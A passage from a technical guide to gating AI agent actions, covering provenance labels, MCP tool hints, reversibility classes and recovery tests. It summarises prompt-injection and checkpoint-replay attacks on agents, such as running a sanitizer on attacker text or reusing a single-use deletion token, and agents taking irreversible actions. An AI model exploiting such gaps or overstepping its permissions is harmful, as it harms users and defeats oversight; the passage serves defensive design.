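In return, the number of successful attacks fell from 152 to none, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. FIDES without enforcement still let 21 through, so hiding the data does not replace the gate. The labelling also helped FIDES reach zero, because AgentDojo has no trust labels and the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own data does not have a list of where attacks will come from.

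The other remedy for label creep is to run a narrow deterministic check, which justifies a better label for the one property it checks. In the chair order, a short function can check that the quantity is a whole number from 1 to 500. The team can then record "whole number from 1 to 500" as established by fixed code, while the quantity itself stays model output. Booking a van that holds 500 chairs can go ahead, because it depends only on the range. The check doesn't justify paying for the chairs, because it can't show that the clerk wanted 40.

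FIDES includes a version of this. Its second model can be limited to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a short list, and the gate can accept such an answer where it would refuse free text. An attacker can't fit a new instruction into a yes or no, but can still change a no to a yes, which is enough to cause harm if the question was whether to make a payment. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the agent they tested, so the AgentDojo results don't show how well it works.

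A check on a component's output also needs a record of the component's input. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may email the public parts of a private report. A function called Sanitize selects the approved fields, and the gate requires the body of the email to come from Sanitize. An attacker can satisfy that rule by having the agent run Sanitize on the attacker's own text. Adding a rule that Sanitize's input must come from the report closed the gap without blocking any legitimate way to do the task. The paper also notes that a better label doesn't itself remove secrets, so someone has to verify that Sanitize drops the private fields.

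### What agent systems assume about unlabelled data

Like Saltzer's forgotten file, a tool that nobody labelled gets whatever the system assigns by default.

FIDES is an experimental part of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's published accounts disagree about how it labels the output of an unlabelled tool. In the documentation, that output counts as untrusted and public, while a piece of content with no label counts as trusted and public. But *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, a Microsoft blog post from 20 May 2026, describes a tool left unlabelled by mistake as trusted and public, and invites comments on a stricter default. The documentation also states that an undeclared tool's output takes the combined label of its inputs. Under that rule, a tool that fetches a stranger's web page from a trusted address would return trusted text. Anyone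 who relies on the default can check it by adding an unlabelled tool to the installed version and seeing which label its output gets.

Even the stricter setting is cautious in only one respect. The "untrusted" label prevents the output from steering sensitive actions, but the "public" label lets the agent post it anywhere that accepts public data. The default therefore fails open if the forgotten tool returns passwords.

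CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted text. One model writes a plan in restricted Python and never receives untrusted text, while another reads that text but has no tools. Nikolaou and colleagues write that CaMeL tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks those tags at each tool call. The equivalent test for CaMeL is to check what source it records for a tool that nobody has described.

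Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It labels each variable by how the plan produces it. Constants in the plan are trusted and output from external tools is untrusted, although the design allows for some trusted tools. In Agenra, every place where data can enter has a declared default label, and the gate blocks any flow that no rule permits. Somebody therefore has to choose a default for each source, and the system cannot check whether that choice is sound.

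The gate has to enforce the label in code, wherever the label comes from. Writing "untrusted source" next to a passage in the prompt isn't enough. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested this on 450 tasks with several openly available models. Each task had one right action and an added statement that pointed to a different one. Changing only the statement's marker from trusted to untrusted altered the model's action in 5.4% of cases, compared with 1.7% when the statement supported the right action. The marker therefore had some effect. But the researchers also removed pieces of valid evidence, and in 2.4% of those comparisons the model chose the wrong action while the unauthorised text remained and the right one once that text was removed too. The cases were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict how often this happens in practice.

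### Working out origins from old logs

Teams often apply the default to a workflow that has run for years without labels. Its logs may list every call and its arguments but not what each call returned. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) presents a method for working out where the arguments came from.

TraceCompiler sorts each argument into one of five classes: a constant, something the user supplied, a copy of an earlier output, a transformation of an earlier output, or a choice that still needs a language model. It classifies values by how they behave, regardless of their names. For example, it treats an access token from a login call as a copy of the login's output because the token expires, even though it may look like a constant within one run.

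TraceCompiler treats a call B as dependent on an earlier call A only if one of B's arguments contains a value that came from A and could not have come from the user's own words, fixed background text, the tool's default values or any other earlier call. If a user pastes in a paragraph and an agent sends it to three analysis tools in turn, simple matching would find the same text in all three calls and chain them together. TraceCompiler instead traces the text to the user and leaves the calls independent. For each dependency it accepts, it records the value, its presumed producer and the origins ruled out. If another origin remains plausible, it marks the dependency "suspected" and does not use it to order the calls. If an irreversible effect is still ambiguous, it produces no runnable workflow.

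When assigning provenance labels, a system should count a suspected dependency as a real one. A missed dependency makes the output's label more trustworthy than it should be, and this error, like any mistakenly granted permission, may go unnoticed.

El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified version of the rule, written as an ordinary program, on synthetic travel conversations with 15,775 known dependencies. About 93% of the dependencies it reported were real (a precision of 0.928). It found about 94% of the real ones (a recall of 0.943) and missed roughly 900. Assuming that each call depends on the previous call gave a precision of only 0.584 and a recall of 0.908.

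These figures are weak evidence about the exclusion rule, as the authors explain. The simplified program excluded so few origins that each value still had about eight candidate producers on average, and it then picked the most recent. When it picked at random from the same candidates, precision fell to 0.403. When it accepted a dependency only if a single candidate remained, it made no mistakes but found just 7% of the dependencies. The data also made the task easier, because matching placeholders already showed which calls shared a value. The program had to work out what produced the value but hardly ever whether there was a dependency.

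The full method, which a language model carries out from written instructions, got 248 of 250 dependencies right in a single run. The researchers did not record the model's version or release its individual answers. A second test, on a simulated set of apps, gave a precision of 0.993. The researchers call this test a self-consistency check because they reconstructed the missing data using an assumption the rule also relies on.

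They had a similar problem with an earlier stage, which groups logs by task. Their published result was 50 groups, with 93% of conversations in a group that matched the conversation's subject. They no longer have the version of the data that produced this result, and the closest they could get with the released data was 12 groups, with 55% of conversations in a matching group. Step 2 of the procedure prevents this kind of loss.

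An inferred origin is therefore a starting point for the list of components, and a live run with tracking switched on should confirm it before anyone relies on the label. The original logs are worth keeping in full. In one example, the exported log merged "add a song" and "remove a song" into a single action and dropped the song identifiers, so nobody could tell from it which songs the agent had changed, or how.

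## Classifying which actions can be undone

Provenance labels show how trustworthy a value is, but not how much harm a wrong value would do. The total for the chair order counts as model output whether the next step saves it in a draft or pays it to the supplier. The gate therefore also needs a reversibility class for each action. Someone has to work out that class for every tool, including tools with poor or missing descriptions.

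### The hints that come with a tool

The Model Context Protocol is a standard through which language models call outside tools. A program called the server offers the tools, and a part of the AI application called the client calls them. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The protocol's reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, defines the hints and lists what a client should assume when one is missing.

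| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool may do more than add things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

A client should therefore assume that a tool with no hints changes things, may destroy something, may do more harm if called twice, and reaches the outside world. PostgreSQL also defaults to the worst case for a function whose behavior is undeclared, but it uses one label where the protocol has four.

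None of the four hints records whether a change can be undone. "Not destructive" comes closest, but it means only that the tool adds things. An email tool only adds a message to an inbox, so its author could truthfully mark it as non-destructive, even though nobody can take the email back. A tool that overwrites files counts as destructive even if a saved copy makes every file easy to restore.

The idempotent hint became more important in July 2026, when the protocol's maintainers removed the client's ability to resume a response after a broken connection. The client now has to send the request again as a new one, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) makes no exception for tools that are not idempotent. HTTP, by contrast, discourages clients from automatically repeating non-idempotent requests. A gate should treat the repeated request as a new action and check whether the original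 call took effect before allowing it.

### The dispute over hints that nobody can trust

A server's author can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to distrust such hints unless they come from a trusted server. In a March 2026 blog post, the protocol's maintainers described the argument over this problem while the hints were still a proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if it were reliable, but asked how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title.

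The maintainers compromised by treating everything as a hint. Clients must distrust hints by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server. The maintainers now accept that a false title does little harm. They still think a read-only hint from an untrusted server is useless, because a client would use it to skip a confirmation, which makes sense only if the hint is true.

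The maintainers also admitted that many servers have no hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Most clients treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it, so someone who installs an unknown server from the internet may have accepted its hints without knowing it. Anyone who relies on a client's defaults can test them by connecting a harmless tool with no hints and seeing whether the client asks before calling it.

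Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, leaves open whether hints should be able to change from one call to the next, and whether a few simple hints are better than a richer vocabulary. The July revision left the four hints unchanged but, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, gave servers a new way to pause a call and ask the user for confirmation. This confirmation step helps when the server is trustworthy, but a malicious server can skip it, so it cannot replace the gate.

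### Reversibility Classes, from R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi published a more direct scheme in November 2026. Their Reversibility Classes consist of five levels, a registry that assigns a level to each of several hundred real tools, and a program that looks up the level of a proposed call.

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
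| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without a person's authorisation |

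R3 adds a level between compensable and irreversible for changes to access, credentials, availability and physical objects. If an agent removes a colleague's access to a folder, an administrator can restore it, but the agent may not be able to.

A change is R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank account number and a log keeps the old one. The log satisfies only the first condition. If the agent cannot edit the field again, or if a payment has already gone to the new account, the change is not R1.

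When a call has several effects, it takes the class of the worst one. A call that the program does not recognise is R4.

The classes describe what a call does when it works as requested, so a tool that moves files but sometimes deletes them would still be classed as a move. This is too optimistic for an unverified tool, which should be classed by the worst thing its permissions allow. If a calendar plugin's login can delete every calendar, the plugin should be classed as a deletion until somebody has checked what it does.

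An action's class describes how reversible it is, not how severe its consequences are. A thank-you note to a customer is R4 because nobody can recall it, while a large payment to the wrong account may be R2 if the bank will reverse it. In the expected-cost rule, the class helps determine whether L is the full loss or only the cost of a repair, but somebody still has to estimate the amount.

### Lowering a class for particular arguments

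The same tool can be harmless or destructive depending on its arguments. The registry therefore lists a base class for each tool, set by its broadest effect, and an ordered list of rules that assign other classes to particular kinds of call. For example, if a file-editing tool has an option to preview an edit without saving it, a rule can lower preview calls to R0. The program uses the first rule that matches. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, it uses the base class.

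Waghmare and Sufi recommend that a rule for lowering a call's class describe one narrow form of call known to be safe. A rule that lowers the class whenever no dangerous words appear can miss harmful calls. For example, a rule that clears any database query without DELETE or DROP would clear TRUNCATE, which empties a table. Even a query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can call a function that changes the database.

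The program gave the expected class in all 738 checks of its 58 lowering rules. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the rules themselves, so the checks show that the program follows its rules but not that the rules are right.

### Why a trusted tool with no hints is still R4

When a tool has no entry in the registry but comes from a trusted server, the program works out a class from the protocol's hints. It asks these questions in order and stops at the first yes:

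1. Is the tool read-only? If so, it is R0.
2. Is it open-world? If so, it is R4.
3. Is it destructive? If so, it is R3.
4. If the answer to all three is no, it is R1.

For a tool with no hints, the program uses the protocol's defaults. Read-only is false by default, so the tool is not R0. Open-world is true by default, so the program classifies the tool as R4 without checking whether it is destructive. Trusting the server doesn't change this result, because trust only means believing the hints its author declared, and this tool has none.

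Marking a tool only as non-destructive leaves it at R4, because tools are open-world by default. Marking it only as closed-world lowers it to R3, because the destructive hint defaults to true. It takes both declarations to reach R1. The read-only hint alone lowers the class from R4 to R0, so it is the hint most worth checking.

The conversion checks whether a tool is open-world before checking whether it is destructive, so an email tool correctly gets R4 even though it destroys nothing. But the conversion is crude. A closed-world tool that only adds things gets R1 even if nobody has established that the agent could remove what it added. No combination of hints gives R2, because no hint records whether a repair exists or what it would require.

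### How often the hints and the registry disagree

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. It lists 333 tools as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore R4. These figures count tools, not calls, so they do not measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

The researchers could verify comparable hints for 481 of the tools. For 118 of these, about a quarter, the class derived from the hints differed from the one in the registry. The hint-derived class was higher for 85 and lower for 33.

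Many of these differences would not affect a gate that refers anything rated R2 or higher to a person. The largest group was 32 tools rated R3 in the registry but R4 according to their hints, and the gate would refer these either way. The choice of source would change the outcome for 61 tools. If the gate used the hints instead of the registry, it would refer 41 tools that it would otherwise let through, and let through 20 that it would otherwise refer.

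The 20 are the more worrying group. Fourteen of them are R4 in the registry, and ten of those are marked read-only in their hints. In each of these ten cases, either a server's author marked a tool as harmless when it can have permanent effects, or the registry is too strict. The comparison cannot show which, because the registry's labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance.

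Sufi, a coauthor of the paper, was the only reviewer of a sample of 150 tools, which included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry. He rated 148 tools and left two undecided for lack of evidence about how they worked. For 139 of the ratings, he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, and were higher for 67 and lower for 6.

This is weak evidence about whether the labels are correct, because Sufi was not independent and had seen the suggestions first. The 51% match rate also does not represent the whole registry, because the sample contains far more R1 and R2 tools than a random one would. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the rate to about 74%.

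The registry and the review differed most on R1, the only class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking. Of the 31 tools that the registry lists as R1, only one kept that class. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. A team should therefore not accept an R1 label from a registry without checking it.

Waghmare and Sufi trace some of the differences to unstated assumptions about who can do the recovery, whether outsiders will notice the change, and whether a possible failure counts. Their rules classify a change by how recoverable it is, even if the system also sends a notification about it, but a reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure will choose a higher class for the same tool. The AI system also made plain mistakes, such as suggesting R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it missed an option that writes the results to a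 file.

### L3M, which works out the class from the code

Another approach derives the class from what a tool's code can access. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Amazon for running agents. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs about the code.

A tool in L3M can affect the world only through a set of named effects, such as reading files, writing files or fetching web pages. Code that tries to go around them does not compile. Each effect has an undo ceiling, which is the most that anyone may claim about undoing it. From strongest to weakest, the ceilings are:

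- read-only, for effects that change nothing;
- reversible, when L3M can restore what was there before;
- agent-reversible, when L3M can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the change;
- irreversible.

A tool is classified by its least reversible effect. A tool that reads a file, edits it and sends a copy to a website is irreversible because L3M can restore the file but can't take back the copy. This rule resembles label propagation.

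The ceiling then determines one of four review tiers, which in the same order are jail, tame, feral and wild. Tokens can lower the tier. These are permissions that a person gives an agent when setting it up. They specify the folders, websites or other places the agent may reach, and the agent cannot forge them. If tokens limit every effect a tool has, the tool is tame whatever its ceiling. Editing a file is tame because L3M can undo it, and fetching a page from an approved website is tame because a token limits where the request can go. Running a shell command, which can do almost anything within its sandbox, is wild because L3M can neither undo it nor limit it with a token. By default, L3M sends every wild call to review.

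A developer needs no evidence to call an effect irreversible, because that claim is always safe. To call it read-only, the developer must name the check that it writes nothing and the assumption behind that check. To call it reversible, the developer must prove that undoing the operation restores exactly the state before it. A developer may also declare a tool less reversible than its effects allow, but L3M will not start if the tool is declared more reversible than they allow.

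These proofs cover only a model of each operation. L3M assumes, without proof, that the code carrying out the operation behaves like the model. While running, L3M reads only the declared ceiling, so the evidence makes a claim more credible but doesn't change how L3M treats the tool. When a tool calls another company's server, its listed effects show that it uses the network, but not what the server does with the request.

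In L3M, the default for forgotten effects applies to AwsAuth, which obtains credentials for Amazon's cloud services and signs requests with them. Because AwsAuth has no entry in the table of ceilings, L3M treats it as irreversible and unlimited, which makes it wild. This applies the workflow rule to a component that the developers wrote themselves.

The one-way burden of proof also answers part of Spahr-Summers's question about untrusted hints. A gate can let an untrusted hint raise a tool's class but never lower it. If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, the gate can accept the hint at little risk, since a false warning leads only to an unnecessary question. Many false warnings would still waste a reviewer's attention, so the gate should record which server they came from.

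### Permanent actions within approved limits

Programmers use Git to store successive versions of their files. "Pushing" sends new versions to a shared copy, called a remote, on another machine. Nobody can be sure of undoing a push, because someone may have already downloaded the files. L3M and Reversibility Classes agree about this but treat the push differently.

L3M lets an agent push to an approved remote without review. Although the push is irreversible, L3M treats it as tame because the person who set up the agent approved the remote in advance. Reversibility Classes classifies deliberately delivering content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete it afterwards. A team can lower other classes if it records a reason, but it cannot lower this one while the action still discloses something. The suggested policy therefore requires a person to authorise the action.

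Without L3M's approach, an agent that pushes its work twenty times a day would ask for approval twenty times, and the person answering would probably stop reading the requests. The weakness is that approving a remote controls where files go but not what they contain. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to read a secret key can copy it into a file and push it, and that limiting the destination does not make every disclosure to it acceptable.

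The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send information out, since prompt injection can make such an agent send out the private data. The protocol's maintainers use his term to explain why hints about a single tool cannot show how risky a session is, because the danger comes from the combination of abilities. L3M's design is meant to assign reading private data and sending it to separate agents, but it does not stop a person from granting one agent both abilities.

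For a gate, it is better to keep the irreversible label and record the permission separately. A team might allow pushes to a private repository that only its members can read, where a leaked key would do limited harm and could be replaced. For a public repository, it might require a person to approve each push, or at least have fixed code scan the files for keys first. If the team instead changed the label to "reversible" when it allowed a push, anyone who later reused the label for a different remote would be misled about what the tool can do.

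### When a sent email counts as repairable

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar vocabulary for a different purpose, which is to let people change their instructions while an agent is working. It classifies actions as Idempotent, Reversible, Compensable or Irreversible, based on how hard it is to adapt afterwards. The closest matches to the other two schemes are as follows.

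| What happened | Reversibility Classes | L3M ceiling | *Revisable by Design* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | R0 | Read-only | Idempotent |
| Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | R1 | Reversible | Reversible |
| A further action can repair the effect at a known cost | R2 | No separate level | Compensable |
| Recovery needs another person or an outside process | R3 | No separate level | No separate level |
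| No acceptable recovery exists | R4 | Irreversible | Irreversible |

Zhai and colleagues use the name "Idempotent" for actions that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. The name can mislead because their formula for it is the ordinary definition of idempotence, which deleting a file also satisfies. A programmer who implemented the formula and ignored the written definition could put deletion in the class that never needs undoing.

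They count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Reversibility Classes rates it R4. Both classifications are reasonable for their purpose. A second message usually repairs the plan if an agent invited guests to the wrong restaurant, but it can't undo the disclosure if the agent sent a customer's bank details to a stranger. A gate has to decide before anyone knows which kind of mistake will occur, so it should use the stricter class unless it can restrict what the email contains.

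Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are Idempotent or Reversible. They claim that if an agent with ratio ρ takes n actions, at least (1 − ρ) × n of them can be expected to have unavoidable costs when instructions change. This holds only if the costly tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's calls as of its tools. For example, an agent with three harmless tools and one email tool has a ratio of 0.75. If it reads 99 files and sends one email, only one of its 100 actions has such a cost, while the formula gives at least 25. A team can estimate how often its gate will stop the agent by counting the calls to each tool in its logs.

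The paper's more useful conclusion is that a better planner cannot make an irreversible action reversible. Reducing the losses requires changing the tools or the order of the work, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving irreversible steps until the end. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, starting again wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps as the paper's method for incorporating a changed instruction, with results of similar quality. The simulated tools were already labelled by class, so the experiment did not test whether anyone can classify real tools correctly.

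### Classifying a new tool

Suppose a team wants to add a tool that marks an invoice as disputed.

1. Give the tool R4 until the classification is finished. Then list everything that a successful call changes, including messages, follow-up jobs and access rights. Use the code or a test copy of the system, because the supplier's description may leave things out. Here the tool changes a status field and also emails the supplier. If nobody has verified that it does only this, add whatever else its login allows, such as deleting invoices.

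2. For each effect, name who would undo it and check that they already have the access they need. If the workflow itself can write the old status back, the change may be R1. If only the accounts manager can do so, it is R3.

3. Classify each effect separately, starting with the worst class. Look for disclosure or permanent loss, then for changes to access or availability, and then for a repair with a known cost and deadline. Use R1 only if the effect meets all three of its conditions. Choose R0 last, after reading every argument the tool accepts, since an option may write a file.

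4. Give the tool the highest class on the list. The email makes this one R4. A team that follows Waghmare and Sufi's convention would first have to decide whether the email is incidental. If it is, the status change alone determines the class. The email should still count if its wording could do harm, for instance by accusing the supplier of fraud.

5. Compare the result with the tool's hints. If the hints suggest a higher class, use that class until somebody can explain the difference. If they suggest a lower one, keep the class from step 4.

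6. Add a lowering rule only for an exact form of call that somebody has shown to be safer. If the tool has an option to switch off the email, the rule can cover calls that explicitly switch it off. Calls that leave the option out keep R4. Test the rule with missing, misspelt and wrongly typed arguments.

7. Store the class with its reasons, the person who would carry out the recovery, and the tool's version. Include the hints in the hash that makes a provenance label lapse, so that a change in either the tool or its hints returns the tool to R4. A claim of R1 or R2 also needs a recovery test, because an undo command may not restore everything or may erase work that someone did later.

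8. Ask a second person to classify the tool from the same list of effects without seeing the first answer. If the two classes differ, find the assumption behind the difference and write it into the record. The gate should use the higher class in the meantime.

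## Proving that an action can be undone

Before a gate moves an action out of the irreversible class, someone has to try the recovery and see what comes back.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

A change is restorable (R1 in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme) only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the authority to write that state back is already in place, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Each condition needs its own evidence.

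To check that a restore recovers everything, a team can decide what the original includes, then restore a copy and compare the two. For a contract, the original might include the comments and sharing settings as well as the text. To check that the workflow can do the restore itself, the team should run it with the workflow's own login, because an administrator may have permissions that the workflow lacks.

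Testing can't show that no outsider saw a change before it was undone, because reading a file leaves no mark on it. The best available evidence is that outsiders had no way to see the change, for instance because the file is in a private folder and no other program collects it until morning.

### Saving the old state first

Many tools keep no history, so the workflow has to capture the earlier state itself. Waghmare and Sufi's contract requires the team to declare in advance what it will save, how it would restore it and how long it will keep the copy. Before each call, the workflow confirms that the copy exists, and the call's log entry identifies the copy. Without that confirmation, the call returns to its stricter class. When the researchers made the capture unavailable for four test files, the calls went back to R4 and none of the edits ran.

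Their program checks that a confirmation of the backup copy arrived, but it doesn't make the copy or inspect its contents, so an empty file could pass. It would be safer to read the copy back and compare its hash with the original's before confirming it. The workflow should also check that nobody edited the original between the capture and the call, because an edit would make the copy out of date.

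Captures may also save reviewers little work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs through their gate. None involved an attack, and most were simulated customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. The gate would have required approval 1,904 times, and simulated captures removed only one of those requests. The captures applied only to additions to private files, which were rare in these tasks. They might save more work in a workflow that edits files often.

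### When recovery destroys later work

Suppose an agent makes a mistaken change *a* to a state *s*, and a colleague then makes a legitimate change *b*. The system now holds b(a(s)). A good recovery produces b(s), the state that would exist if only the colleague had acted. Restoring a copy saved before the mistake produces s, which removes both the mistake and the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four small text files with different characters and line endings. They applied one edit to represent the agent's mistake and, in some trials, a second to represent a colleague's work. They tried three ways of recovering. The most elaborate, a three-way merge, uses the captured original to separate the two edits and is meant to remove only the agent's.

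| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mistake removed | Mistake removed | Mistake removed |
| A different paragraph | Mistake removed, colleague's work erased | Recovery stopped, colleague's work kept | Mistake removed, colleague's work kept |
| The same line | Mistake removed, colleague's work erased | Recovery stopped, colleague's work kept | Recovery stopped, colleague's work kept |

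The result was the same for all four files in every cell. Where the recovery stopped, the mistake stayed in the file until a person could correct it, so those cases fail the second condition for exact restoration.

Undoing an action can fail in similar ways in programs that keep a history. In Git, a commit records a new version on a branch, and a "soft reset" moves the branch back without changing the files. A soft reset after an ordinary commit restored everything the researchers measured. But when the commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset left the files looking right and lost the markers that Git keeps while a merge is pending. In another scenario, a contributor committed after the agent did, so going back one commit took the contributor's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. A guard that first checked whether the branch had moved stopped the undo and kept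 the contributor's commit.

With SQLite, a small database built into many applications, the agent created a table and the recovery dropped it. That worked for a plain table, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table stayed behind. If someone had added a row before the recovery ran, dropping the table erased that row too. A test that compared only the start and end states would have passed this recovery, because the two matched exactly.

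Changes to existing rows needed a different approach, because the tool made each update final before it returned, so a later "rollback" command had nothing to cancel. The researchers could use the captured old values to reverse an update, but only if nobody had changed the row since. This preserved later edits to other rows, and if someone had edited the same row, the reversal changed nothing. Each Git and SQLite scenario used two small fixtures, and both gave the same result.

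Whether closing a browser tab can be undone can depend on the page and the browser setup. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which supports formatting, was lost in all three. A draft that the page saved after every edit returned in full in all three, though in Chromium and Firefox it was missing when the browser restarted with a different user profile. The study covered 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated every case once. The browsers ran in different ways, which may explain some of the differences between them.

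Waghmare and Sufi chose all these cases to test particular recovery claims, and they built the files, databases and web pages themselves. The results are good evidence that recovery can fail in these ways, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Every later edit finished before the recovery began, so Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when a colleague saves a file during the restore.

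### Postponing the permanent step

A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. Waghmare and Sufi ran two previews of file edits, and both left the file unchanged, which supports classifying the preview as harmless. The real edit keeps its own class, because a preview only gives someone a chance to stop it. The system may also change between the preview and the real action. A script that lists 12 expired accounts at noon might find 15 an hour later, so it should delete the 12 that somebody approved instead of running the search again.

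Staging applies the same idea to a group of changes. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway, which hosts applications and databases, lets customers collect changes to a project and review them before any take effect. Staging helps only if the agent cannot make the same changes another way.

Delayed deletion hides the data at once but erases it later. If the workflow can cancel the deletion without outside help, it can restore the data until the delay ends. Replit (2025), which offers a service for building software with AI, announced that it would keep deleted databases for seven days, but at first customers had to ask its support staff to restore one. Recovery that depends on another company's staff is R3, however reliable they are.

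The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake. A 48-hour window that opens on Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. A delay protects the data, but a website that depends on it is still down while the database is missing.

### Repairing what cannot be restored

Some effects are permanent but repairable. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a series of steps in which each step has a compensating step that repairs its effects. If a step fails, the workflow runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

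*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of language-model agents. In its example, the system books a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin. The airline may charge a fee, so the traveller may not get all their money back. The bookings are therefore compensable (R2) rather than restorable.

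An action may be reversible only for a limited time. For example, once a hotel's cancellation deadline has passed, cancelling may cost as much as the room. A team should therefore record the cost and deadline of each compensating step, and make the least refundable booking last.

Chang and Geng tested their system on scheduling puzzles about a family dinner and a wedding, not on real bookings, so their tests provide no evidence that cancellations succeed. In the wedding puzzle, a guest called Pat had reached the airport at 12:40, before a traffic warning at 1:00, but the language model DeepSeek R1 then produced a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport after the warning. A model that loses track of completed steps can't identify which ones to compensate, so the workflow should keep a record of them outside the model.

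A gate can also look for a way to undo an action before the action runs. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches for an inverse sequence, meaning a series of tool calls that would reverse the action. A person first lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others, and gives each pairing a confidence weight w between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores w, a compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where loss represents what cannot be recovered, such as a fee, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence takes the lowest score among its steps, and the gate refuses the action if that score is below 0.80.

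For example, a cancellation with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. If the loss were 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block the booking.

Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six language models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In retail it mostly lowered the score, and many of the calls it blocked were returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately have requested.

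The search for inverses may not explain the gains. In one airline test, the researchers removed so many pairings that POLAR had no usable inverse and rejected nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. POLAR also never ran the inverses it found. An inverse found this way usefully suggests what to test, but it isn't enough to justify a milder class.

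### Rewinding an agent leaves outside effects in place

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation and working state. After a crash or a mistake, the system can restore an earlier checkpoint and let the agent try again. This restores only what the checkpoint contains, so it doesn't undo everything the agent did.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends 500 dollars to Bob. The agent invents a reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. A receipt service that Bob controls then returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The system restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and sends the money again.

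Banks can catch repeated transfers by comparing reference numbers, but only if a retry carries the same number as the original. A language model writes the request afresh and may invent a new number, in which case the bank treats the second transfer as a separate payment. In the researchers' simulated bank, all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 trials without one did. The researchers tested only one model, Qwen3-32B, and placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible step, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

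Restoring a checkpoint can also restore a used permission. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores a checkpoint from when the agent still held the token, then directs it to delete another customer's data. The attack worked in both trials when the server checked only the token's signature. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

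ACRFence, the proposed defence, would log each irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If a new call meant the same as a logged one, the agent would get the recorded reply and the call would not run again. If they differed, ACRFence would block the new call until someone explicitly started a separate branch of work. Zheng and colleagues did not test ACRFence itself, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be manipulated by an attacker.

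For payments, a simpler defence is for fixed code to derive the reference number from the invoice. A retry then carries the same number whatever the model writes, so the bank can recognise the duplicate if it checks the number. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a later paper, describes ACRFence's evidence as a proof of concept and a survey of reported issues, and instead measures how five agent frameworks behave when they resume.

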